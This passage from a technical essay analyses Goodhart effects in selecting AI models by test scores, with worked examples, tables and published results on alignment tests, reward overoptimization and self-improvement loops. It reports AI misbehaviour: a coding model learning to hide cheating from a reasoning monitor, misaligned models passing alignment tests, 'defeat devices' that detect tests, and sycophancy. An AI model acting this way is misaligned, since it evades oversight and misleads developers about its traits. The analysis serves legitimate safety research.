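If no candidate has the error, the scores equal the traits and the developer picks the best model. If exactly one candidate has it, that candidate wins regardless of its trait, so the winner's trait is average in expectation. Adding candidates slightly raises the best score among those without the error, but makes it much more likely that at least one candidate has it. When the number of candidates increases from 20 to 200, the winner's score nearly triples while its trait falls by almost half.

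With 1,000 candidates, about ten have the error. The error has a fixed size, so all ten get the same bonus, and the developer is in effect choosing the best of ten by their true traits. The winner's trait therefore climbs again. An error that can never exceed 10 is light-tailed, so the favourable theorem applies, but with 200 candidates the winner's trait is still at the bottom of the dip.

The two tests in the table have the same reliability. With 10 or 20 candidates, the one with rare large errors picks better models, but with 200 it picks much worse ones. A developer who knows only r can't tell which case applies. The discount described earlier, which multiplies the winner's lead by r, would put the expected trait at about 4.8 for a score of 9.5, nearly six times the true figure.

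Scores on a ten-point scale can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, because the scale limits the error. With such scores, it matters instead whether the test's faults raise the scores of a small share of candidates much more than those of the rest.

### When the error depends on the trait

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these results. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a measure works in familiar situations and fails in others, and that this kind of failure is very different from independent noise. For example, smiles normally indicate happy people, but would not in a world full of lifelike dolls. Kwa and Thomas had listed independence as a strong assumption that real cases violate.

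Light tails are no longer a safeguard when the error depends on the trait. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the trait is standard normal and only candidates with traits between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. At a high threshold, almost every candidate that passes has a trait in this range, because a large error is much more common than an equally large trait. Selection therefore can't raise the expected trait above 1.

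The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1. Within the middle group, candidates with traits near 1 need smaller errors to pass than the others do, so at high thresholds most of those who pass have traits near 1. The example still shows that dependence can cap the expected trait. If candidates with traits between −2 and −1 had these errors instead, the expected trait of those selected would approach −1. The developer would then do worse than by picking at random, even though the test is unbiased at every trait level and has no heavy-tailed error.

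El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited. In their example, the error has the same mean and variance at every trait level, but very large errors are more common where the trait is lower. As selection gets stricter, it favours lower and lower trait levels. A developer who checked the mean and variance of the error at each trait level would not detect the problem.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption for two families of distributions and sorts the outcomes into four types.

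| Outcome as the threshold rises | Correlation of score and trait among those that pass | Expected trait of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

In an earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" differently, to mean a negative correlation among the top scorers. Their example of an evenly spread trait with power-law error was strong in that sense, but it is weak in the new sense because the trait returns to its average, not its minimum.

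In the first family, trait and error are jointly normal and may be correlated, with the trait varying more than the error. At high thresholds, the expected trait is roughly t multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Cov}(T,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,X)},$$

which equals r when the covariance is zero. The trait keeps rising, so the outcome is benign. If the error varies more than the trait, a strongly negative covariance can make this fraction negative. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, it is −0.25. The score would then point the wrong way for ordinary candidates too, and a comparison of a few dozen models would probably reveal it.

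In the second family, the trait follows an exponential distribution, so its minimum is zero. The error has a power-law tail and tends to be larger where the trait is smaller. The expected trait falls towards zero, so the outcome is strong. Surprisingly, the expected trait falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because large errors are then more closely tied to very low traits.

Majka and El-Mhamdi state in their abstract that dependence between trait and discrepancy does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, but they prove this only for jointly normal variables. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the variables are light-tailed but not jointly normal. The trait would rise without limit if the two were independent, but their dependence makes it stop at 1.

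### Traits that are best in moderation

A high score can also lead to a worse model even when the test measures the trait accurately, because developers want many traits only up to a point. A warm assistant encourages people, but one that is too eager to please may stop correcting them, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update.

Suppose true warmth has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example, and the best level is 73. The table measures harm as the average squared distance from 73.

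| Selection | Expected true warmth | Average squared distance from 73 |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 70.0 | 13.0 |
| Best of 20, test without error | 73.7 | 1.6 |
| Best of 100, test without error | 75.0 | 4.8 |
| Best of 100, error with SD 3 | 72.8 | 3.0 |

With an error-free test, searching 100 candidates instead of 20 makes the result worse, because the winner overshoots the best level by two points. The noisy test does better with 100 candidates, since its errors keep the developer from finding the warmest ones. A more reliable test is the main remedy for regressional Goodhart, but it makes this problem worse unless the developer also switches to picking the candidate that scores closest to 73.

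The best-known evidence that warmth has drawbacks is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They fine-tuned five language models of different sizes and families to reply with more warmth and empathy, then compared each with its original on tasks where wrong answers could do harm. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They promoted conspiracy theories, got facts wrong and gave poor medical advice more often. They were also more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase in errors.

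Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer rather than choosing among models that already differed in warmth. Fine-tuning on warm replies may teach a model to avoid contradicting people, but a checkpoint that happens to be slightly warmer than others may not have learned to do this. They also compared only two levels of warmth for each model, before and after training. The results support a trade-off between warmth and accuracy, but they can't show which level of warmth is best or whether the harm accelerates as warmth increases.

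How much selecting for warmth also selects for sycophancy depends on the correlation between the two across the candidates. Suppose the correlation between a candidate's warmth score and its true sycophancy is 0.4, and both are normally distributed. The warmest-scoring of 20 candidates is expected to score 1.87 standard deviations above average on warmth, so it is expected to be 0.4 × 1.87, or about 0.75, standard deviations more sycophantic than average. Expected sycophancy rises linearly with the warmth score. Choosing a higher score makes the model worse overall only if the harm from the added sycophancy outweighs the benefit of the added warmth, which may happen at high levels or at every level.

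### Telling extremal from regressional failure

Normally distributed noise can produce a large selection gap even while the trait keeps rising with the score, as in the earlier warmth example, so a large gap is not evidence of extremal Goodhart. To tell extremal from regressional Goodhart, a developer needs to measure the trait separately and check how it changes as the score rises. If trait and error are normal and independent, the expected trait rises with the score in a straight line of slope r, even at the highest scores. If the measured trait levels off or falls near the top, at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

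Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this kind of comparison for answers. A language model wrote n answers to a prompt, and a small reward model, trained to predict which answer is better, picked the one it scored highest. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied both the training labels and the true scores. As n rose, the true score of the chosen answer first increased and then fell. It followed

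$$\text{true score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d measures the strength of selection. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. Larger picking models had a smaller β, so selection by them did less damage.

They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better in its training data, a reward model might learn to reward length and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. However, they note that the curve rules out only regressional Goodhart with a normally distributed true score and error, which would give a steady rise. Either the noise has another distribution or another mechanism is at work.

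Heavy-tailed noise is one possible cause, and it shows that the boundary between regressional and extremal Goodhart is unclear. The decline that Kwa and Thomas derived has the shape people expect from extremal Goodhart, but they class it as regressional because the error is independent of the trait. The 1% example also fits their classification, since selection favours the error throughout. But the relation between score and trait among ordinary candidates poorly predicts the relation among top scorers, so the example also fits the definition of extremal Goodhart as a changed relation at extreme values.

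Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. Its scores for sequences of random tokens gave less clear evidence. A search for texts with extreme scores found no scores high enough to cause the catastrophic effect. Light-tailed, independent error should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are dependent. They say it is also possible that a better search would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models differ from the open ones.

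In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against inferring a Goodhart category from a symptom. Each category needs evidence of its own mechanism, and neither sensitivity to prompt wording nor a model gaming its evaluation is enough to identify one. They rank evidence in four levels, from weakest to strongest: a symptom, such as judges who disagree; a link between that symptom and repeated selection; an experiment that changes the selection or the error and measures both score and target; and an explanation of the mechanism that survives competing tests. Only the last two justify causal claims.

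By this standard, Gao and colleagues have experimental evidence that stronger selection eventually harms the chosen answers, but their view that the cause is extremal is still an interpretation. The checkpoint experiment described earlier, which uses a second measure that does not share the test's faults, would have to cover every score level. The second measure would have its own errors, so a dip among a few top checkpoints could be chance.

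A developer has the least data at the top of the ranking. In the 1% example, a set of 20 candidates has an 82% chance of containing none with the error, and the relation between score and trait would then look perfect. A set of 200 would contain about two, which would stand out in a plot because their scores would be near 10 while almost all the others lay between −3 and 3. A bonus of 2 or 3 standard deviations would be much harder to see, because ordinary candidates reach such scores too. To recognise it, the developer would have to compare the top checkpoints' transcripts with those of average ones and look for habits that raise the score without adding to the trait.

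## How choosing by a score differs from training on it

A developer who can measure a trait can either test finished models and discard those that score badly, or build the score into training so that every update pushes it up. Training on a score is risky because the model may learn to score well without having the trait. The alignment researcher Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that a test that would be useless for training can still be worth using to choose between models, and that choosing by a score is not just a milder version of the mistake of training on it.

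### MacDermott's argument

He sets up an example with three premises.

1. A developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend.
2. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. These rates apply to models trained with ideas from the list.
3. The test is easy to get around. Any misaligned model that fails it has almost the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as some misaligned model that passes.

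Suppose the developer trains a model with a random idea from the list, tests it at the end, and, if it fails, throws it away and starts again with another random idea. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. The model the developer keeps therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get it.

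Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. MacDermott thinks the chance of an aligned model then probably stays at 10%, because misaligned models that would have failed the test become undetectably misaligned. He grants that the mathematics alone doesn't settle this.

Drawing afresh gives 50% because the test has no influence on how any model is trained. The kept model may be the first one trained, or the second after one failure, and so on, which gives

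$$P(\text{kept model is aligned}) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} P(\text{fail})^k\,P(\text{aligned and pass}) = \frac{P(\text{aligned and pass})}{P(\text{pass})}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that a model is aligned given that it passes, which is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the third premise, because it doesn't matter that a failing model has a passing neighbour if nobody moves the model towards it.

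Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly makes whichever small change to the model's weights would reduce the loss fastest. For a misaligned model that fails the test, the smallest change that avoids the penalty is to become a misaligned model that passes, while becoming aligned may require a much larger change. The 10% pass rate among misaligned models no longer holds, because it applied to models that nobody had trained against the test. If training gets all the aligned models and half of the misaligned ones to pass, a passing model has an 18% chance of being aligned. If every model passes, the chance is back to 10%.

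MacDermott illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first one who succeeds probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize for translating it, so anyone who walks past can look up the translation.

Researchers at OpenAI saw something like Bob's result when they penalised a coding model whenever a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in that reasoning.

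Even on MacDermott's numbers, half of the models that pass are misaligned. That is far lower than the 90% before testing, but few people would want to release a powerful model on those odds. Repeating the same test may not help, since stable errors recur. A second test with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would help much more. On average, it would pass 8.1 of the 9 aligned models and 0.9 of the 9 misaligned ones, so 90% of the remaining models would be aligned.

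### What happens when the premises fail

In MacDermott's example, the developer accepts any model that passes, but MacDermott acknowledges that real developers usually try to get the validation score as high as possible. Whether that helps depends on which models get the highest scores. The table compares two invented cases, both with his 10% base rate and 90% accuracy. In the first, scores are normally distributed with the same spread for aligned and misaligned models, and aligned models score higher on average. In the second, one candidate in 100 is a misaligned model that outscores all the others, and among the other models that pass, the score is unrelated to alignment.

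| Rule | Chance of an aligned model, normal scores | Chance of an aligned model, rare exploiting candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Draw until one passes | 50% | 50% |
| Take the top score of 20 | 77% | 42% |
| Take the top score of 100 | 98% | 19% |

The two cases are indistinguishable if the developer accepts any model that passes. Choosing the top scorer instead is much better in one case and worse in the other, and the gap widens as the number of candidates grows. A developer who doesn't know what its top scorers are like may lose some benefit by accepting any pass, but it also avoids searching for the model that best exploits the test.

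The ideas on the list may also succeed or fail together. One commenter objected that alignment is either fairly easy, in which case many ideas will work, or hard, in which case almost none will. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps going until something passes will end up with a passing model in either situation, so on average that model has only a 10% chance of being aligned. Each failure is evidence that nothing on the list works. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance of being aligned, and if the first two fail and the third passes, the third has about a 1% chance.

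In a milder version, there is a 20% chance that half of the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. A developer who draws ideas until one passes then gets an aligned model 18% of the time. MacDermott agreed that the test matters only if some ideas work and others don't, but he expects this to be true even if alignment turns out to be easy. His argument applies poorly to checkpoints from a single training run, because they share a recipe and most of their training data. If the recipe causes a fault, every checkpoint probably has it, so the developer learns little by discarding one and testing the next.

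A low base rate weakens selection as much as correlation does. MacDermott considers a case where 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Choosing by the test then raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%, and he accepts that the outlook would be bleak. Even the original test, with its 90% accuracy, would raise it only to about 8%. A low base rate matters less for an ordinary trait such as warmth, since a developer rarely needs a one-in-a-hundred candidate.

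In real development, the most doubtful premise is that each attempt is a fresh random draw. MacDermott acknowledges that developers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, but he thinks a lot of what they try is still random. Machine learning practice supports him to some extent. Developers routinely compare models on validation data kept out of training, and although they can overfit to these data, they do so much less than when they train on them.

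The size of this difference depends on what a developer does after a model fails the test. If the developer starts again with an unrelated idea, the calculation holds. If it makes a small change to the failed model and retests it, it is searching near a misaligned model, which is where misaligned models that pass are found, according to the third premise. Repeated patching by hand can therefore go wrong in the same way as gradient descent, but more slowly, and the effect builds up when the developer reuses one test for many rounds.

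### The reply that both methods change the distribution

A published reply to MacDermott rejects the idea that choosing is fundamentally better than training. Both methods change the distribution of models that a developer ends up with, and the reply sees nothing special about the distribution that training happens to produce without the test. It compares the methods using Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

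$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

In MacDermott's example, the first factor on the right is 9 and the second is 1/9, so the odds are even. Training on the test lowers the first factor, because more misaligned models learn to pass. It may also raise the second, if some of the pressure makes models better. Training that lowers the first factor from 9 to 3 beats discarding if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 25%. If training makes the test worthless, it has to raise the share above 50%.

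According to the reply, the share might rise because a model may be too weak early in training to fool a test, and the values it forms then may persist as it becomes more capable. A test that any finished model could fool might therefore still have steered the model well while its values were forming.

The reply also argues that closeness in weights is not enough to predict what gradient descent will do, because the rest of the loss matters too. If the ordinary training loss is ten units lower for misaligned models that fail than for their neighbours that pass, a one-unit penalty for failing will change little. If the ordinary loss is the same for both, that penalty could lead nearly all of them to pass.

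The choice also depends on how many large training runs a developer can afford. In the example, 82% of finished models fail. A developer who can afford only one run, and who will release the result whatever the test shows, gets no benefit from a rule for discarding models. For that developer, training on the test is better if it raises the share of aligned models at all. For a developer who can afford several runs, the reply recommends using the failures to identify and drop bad training ideas, as a better approach than discarding models one by one.

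The algebra is right, and it rules out the claim that choosing always beats training. But the reply contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often training on a test raises the share of aligned models enough to make up for the loss of the test. A developer that trains on its only test can't check whether this happened, because it no longer has a working test. Discarding models doesn't change the test's error rates, which is a practical advantage even when the two methods give equal odds.

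### The claim that benchmark selection works like training on ratings

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, puts selection and training in the same category. The title refers to the software that Volkswagen's diesel cars used to detect an emissions test and reduce their emissions during it. In Ferrara's sense, a model has a defeat device if some property of the input distinguishes tests from real use, the model's behaviour changes with that property, nobody declares the change, and the change improves the test result.

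According to the paper, such a device could arise through selection by the whole field. Developers promote models that score well on well-known benchmarks and build the next generation to do better on them. Ferrara calls this "functionally identical to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which a model trains on people's ratings of its answers.

The comparison is reasonable in that both processes favour whatever raises the score, but it overstates how similarly they work. Reinforcement learning changes one model's weights after each batch of rated answers, whereas benchmark results affect the next model only through people's decisions about data, methods and which models to keep. The process is more like training if those people respond to every score, and closer to MacDermott's fresh draws if they only drop the worst models.

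The paper's field-level example is Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of this chat model to the LMArena leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version to the public. Ferrara classes this as engineered, since the developer submitted a version that suited the test. It isn't evidence that selection alone can produce a model that recognises tests. The paper is a synthesis with no experiments of its own, but it proposes a relevant one, in which researchers would vary the cues that might reveal a test and see whether models from different companies react to the same ones.

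### When a failed model gets another try

Retesting can undo the benefit of discarding without any change to a model. Suppose that MacDermott's developer gives a failed model the same test again, up to five tests in all, and accepts it if it passes once. Suppose also that the errors are random and independent from one test to the next. An aligned model fails all five with a probability of 0.1⁵, so it almost always gets through. A misaligned model gets through with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The share of accepted models that are aligned is then

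$$\frac{0.1\times(1-0.1^5)}{0.1\times(1-0.1^5)+0.9\times(1-0.9^5)} \approx 21\%.$$

| Most tests allowed per model | Aligned models accepted | Misaligned models accepted | Share of accepted models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 29% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65% | 15% |

Giving failed models a second attempt mostly helps misaligned models, because they make up most of the failures. It can still seem fair, since one in ten aligned models fails by bad luck. With enough attempts, every model passes, and the share of aligned models among those that pass returns to 10%.

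The acceptance rule causes the damage, not the extra tests. If the developer gives every model five tests and requires at least three passes, 99% of aligned models and under 1% of misaligned ones get through, and 93% of accepted models are aligned. These figures assume that errors are independent from one test to the next. If errors are stable, so that each model gets the same result every time, retesting changes nothing under either rule, and the aligned share of accepted models stays at 50%.

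A team can follow the "any pass counts" rule without intending to, if it reruns an audit when the first result looks odd but never when the result is good.

### How much pressure selection applies

Choosing a model by its score can put far less information about the test into the model than training on the score can. Identifying the winner among N candidates takes at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. That is 4.3 bits for 20 candidates and 6.6 for 100. If a judge instead marks 100,000 conversations as good or bad during training, those marks can provide up to 100,000 bits of information about the judge's preferences to shape the weights, though training will use far less than that.

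The small number of bits limits how much choosing can raise the probability of a fault. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction q of the candidates a developer could have produced. The winner can have the fault only if at least one of the N candidates has it, and the probability of that is at most N × q. A fault that occurs in one candidate in a million will therefore be in the best of 20 at most 20 times in a million, however much the test rewards it. Training has no such limit. In Africa and Mani's sycophancy experiment, about 20 training examples were enough to make models usually confirm wrong answers.

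Choosing by a score gives little protection against common faults, though. If 5% of candidates can exploit the test, the upper limit on the chance of choosing one of them from a pool of 20 is 100%, which rules nothing out. At least one of the 20 will have the fault 64% of the time.

Research on language models usually measures this kind of pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely an outcome has become than it was before. For best-of-n it takes only a short calculation. Let u be a candidate's rank in the original distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Before selection every rank is equally likely, and the winner's rank has density n uⁿ⁻¹. So

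$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 20, the formula gives 2.05, or 3.0 bits. It assumes that no two candidates tie. If all the candidates are identical, choosing among them changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but later proofs showed it is an upper limit.

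KL also limits how far selection can move the trait itself. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof for normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of σ. For any positive number t, the average gain from a selection with divergence K is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The value of t that makes this smallest gives

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

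In the earlier warmth example, σ is 2 points, so choosing one of 20 checkpoints by score can raise average true warmth by at most 4.0 points over picking one at random. A perfect test raises it by 3.7 points and the noisy test by 2.1. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, choosing the best-scoring checkpoint also can't lower average true warmth by more than 4.0 points, however bad the test is.

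### Best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known direct comparison, from 2022, involves choosing answers rather than whole models. Gao and colleagues, whose best-of-n results appeared above, also used reinforcement learning to train a GPT-3-series model against the same kind of small reward model, and again took the true scores from the larger reward model. Unlike best-of-n, this training changed the language model's weights. In the table, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are fitted separately for each method.

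| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of KL | Roughly with ln n | Roughly with the square of the number of training steps |
| True score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Peak of the true score | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |

With reinforcement learning, the true score also rose and then fell, but it took far more KL to reach either stage. Training therefore did less harm per unit of KL, but Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods this way, so the result doesn't show that training is safer. A change unrelated to the reward adds to the KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, whereas each training step starts from the model produced by the previous step, and much of the resulting change may be irrelevant to the score.

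When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the results were much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between that score and the true one, but it eventually reached a higher true score than best-of-n. So in this experiment training on a score was not clearly worse than choosing by it, which is some evidence against treating training as hopeless. It doesn't refute MacDermott, whose example depends on a test that a misaligned model can easily get around. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones.

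They also tried adding an explicit KL penalty during training. At a given KL, training with the penalty reached a higher score from the small reward model, but not a higher true score. The penalty's effect on the true score was much like that of stopping earlier. They suspected that this result was sensitive to the training settings.

Later work has mostly made the theory more precise. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to the ideal solution of KL-limited reinforcement learning. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites findings that best-of-n often wins more comparisons at a given KL than reinforcement learning does in practice. Both can be true if actual training falls short of the ideal, as the extra KL in the 2022 experiment suggests.

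Aouad and colleagues asked how much pressure a score can support, given the data behind it. In their model, a reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain then can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once K passes the logarithm, more selection pressure can't raise the limit and risks favouring the reward model's errors. Tests of this prediction used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best true score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln M, a curve that explained 95% to 99% of the variation (R²). For the smallest reward model, a curve in ln M itself fitted about equally well, so the very slow growth is more certain than its exact shape.

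Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which gives each answer a weight that rises exponentially with its score. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach the same solution if it worked perfectly. But they calculated it by reweighting 8,192 answers per prompt from an unchanged model, so only answers the model had already given could appear. Gradient descent on the weights is not restricted to those answers, and they leave tests with actual training to future work.

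## What happens when selection is repeated

So far the developer has chosen once from a fixed set of candidates. Usually the developer then creates new variants from the chosen model, tests them in the same way, and chooses again.

Suppose the developer trains 20 new variants from the winner in the warmth example. They start with its weights, so they keep much of its warmth and many of the habits that raise its score without making it warmer. A variant has to beat a score of 76.7 to replace its parent, and almost five points of that score were luck. People also look at which scenarios went badly and change the data or the training settings before the next round, so the test influences the next models even though nobody trains on it.

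Repeated selection has three separate effects. Reported progress is too large, because each accepted improvement includes some luck. A parent with a lucky score can outscore better successors and remain selected. Stable error can also build up, because each generation starts with the faults that raised its ancestors' scores. Retesting with new questions from the same source and the same judge would reveal the first effect but mostly miss the third.

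### Measured and real progress in self-improvement loops

The most detailed evidence on the first effect comes from Hu and Tang, whose Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. Each run starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every generation, the model receives the current instruction and four mistakes made with it, then writes four new versions. The program scores them on a selection set that stays the same throughout the run. The best version replaces the current one if it scores higher, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance.

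The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The main study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, selection sets of 16, 64 or 256 questions, and eight runs of each configuration. Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses in writing before the first run. They took the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved only the measurement. They measured real accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

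| Model and task, greedy acceptance | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score minus real accuracy, 16 questions | Final score minus real accuracy, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With a selection set of 16 questions on Banking77, the score rose by 12.5 percentage points over the run, but real accuracy did not improve. A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference to instruction quality on the other two tasks. It made the final score much more accurate on all three tasks, although the improvement on Banking77 fell just short of statistical significance.

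Hu and Tang also compared measured and real gains after 19 generations, adding runs with newer or larger models. The measured gain in the next table is the real gain plus the bias they report.

| | 16 questions | 64 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | 17.0 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| Real gain | 6.2 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Bias of the measured gain | +10.8 | +6.1 | +1.8 |
| Typical error of the measured gain | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
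| Typical error of a gain measured on 64 fresh questions | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

The measured gains were similar for all three sizes, but the real gain was more than twice as large with 256 questions as with 16. Part of that difference arises because the first two columns include runs with stricter acceptance rules, which kept few changes, while the last column contains only greedy runs. Among the main study's greedy runs, real gains averaged about 7, 9 and 12 points, so they still rose with the number of questions, but by less.

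The last row shows the result of an audit that scored only the first and current instructions, using 64 questions not used in selection. The audit removed the bias and took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a run with 16 questions normally uses. The remaining error of 5.7 points was about as large as the average real gain, so one audit can't show whether a particular run made modest progress. With 256 selection questions, the biased measurement was closer to the truth than the 64-question audit, because its bias was small and it had less noise.

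Stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs, even though one of them improved single decisions. One rule chose the best version on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Another used a pilot run to estimate how good new versions usually were, and discounted the measured gains based on that estimate. With 16 questions, these rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, differences that could be due to chance. A conventional significance test at the 5% level accepted almost nothing, and its real gains on TREC were lower than those of greedy acceptance by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 points for the larger one. When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions, the pilot-based rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision with 16 questions.

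The gap between measured and real gains was even larger in follow-up runs with newer models. When Qwen3.5-4B refined an already competent instruction, with selection on 16 questions, the measured gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. When the instruction optimizer GEPA started from a strong program and selected on 16 questions, the measured gain was 25 points on both tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

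These experiments select instructions by task accuracy, whereas a trait test would be used to select checkpoints by trait scores. Judges and simulated users add noise to trait scores, which would make the overstatement larger for the same number of items. But a serious audit has far more than 16 scenarios, which would make the overstatement smaller. The figures therefore can't be used as estimates for a trait test, although the same effect can occur whenever scores are noisy and the developer reuses the test.

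### How a lucky parent blocks better successors

A candidate's measured improvement is its own score minus its parent's, so a parent's lucky score lowers the measured improvement of every candidate compared with it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In the warmth example, suppose the parent has a true level of 72 and a stored score of 76.7, and the error in each new test has a standard deviation of 3.

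| Challenger's true warmth | Chance of beating the stored score | Chance of winning if the parent is retested |
|---|---|---|
| 74, warmer than the parent | 18% | 68% |
| 70, less warm than the parent | 1% | 32% |

When luck has inflated the current model's score, most of the better challengers fail to beat that score, but so do nearly all of the worse ones. Whether this does harm depends on how many challengers are really better.

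In the instruction experiments, only 4% to 39% of new versions after the first generation improved on the current one, depending on the model and task. In late generations of runs with 256 selection questions, fewer than 2% of new versions beat the current one on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out questions. Nearly all of the apparent improvements that the selection set missed were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so they may not have been real.

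Other results fit lock-in but don't prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gains from changes accepted after the first exceeded the true gains by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 points predicted by a model that assumes fresh questions. A stored score that is hard to beat would produce this smaller overstatement, because part of a challenger's luck only cancels its parent's luck.

Hu and Tang also drew a new selection set of 64 questions in every generation. Across three runs on TREC, the program accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when the questions stayed the same, and 39% of them were harmful, compared with 25%. The final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are weak evidence, and the runs with fresh questions also produced fewer valid versions to choose from. Still, a developer can't assume that removing lock-in will improve the result. If most new variants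 are worse than their parent, a bar that is too high helps keep a lucky but inferior variant from replacing it.

A high bar also favours variants that exploit the test, just as a strict threshold does.

### How stable error builds up

Retesting each generation removes old luck from the scores but leaves inherited stable error in place. Suppose the developer keeps repeating the earlier choice, in which the best of 20 candidates gained 2.5 points of trait, 2.5 of stable error and 0.6 of luck. If variants fully inherit their parent's trait and stable error and vary around those levels as before, five rounds add about 12.4 points of each. Only the last winner's 0.6 points of luck remain in the score. The selection gap is then about 13 points, and a retest would reveal only about 0.6 of them.

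The example exaggerates the growth, because ratings have a maximum and variants of a heavily selected model are often worse on average than the model itself, as in the instruction experiments. But it explains why the latest retest can look reassuring while the gap grows.

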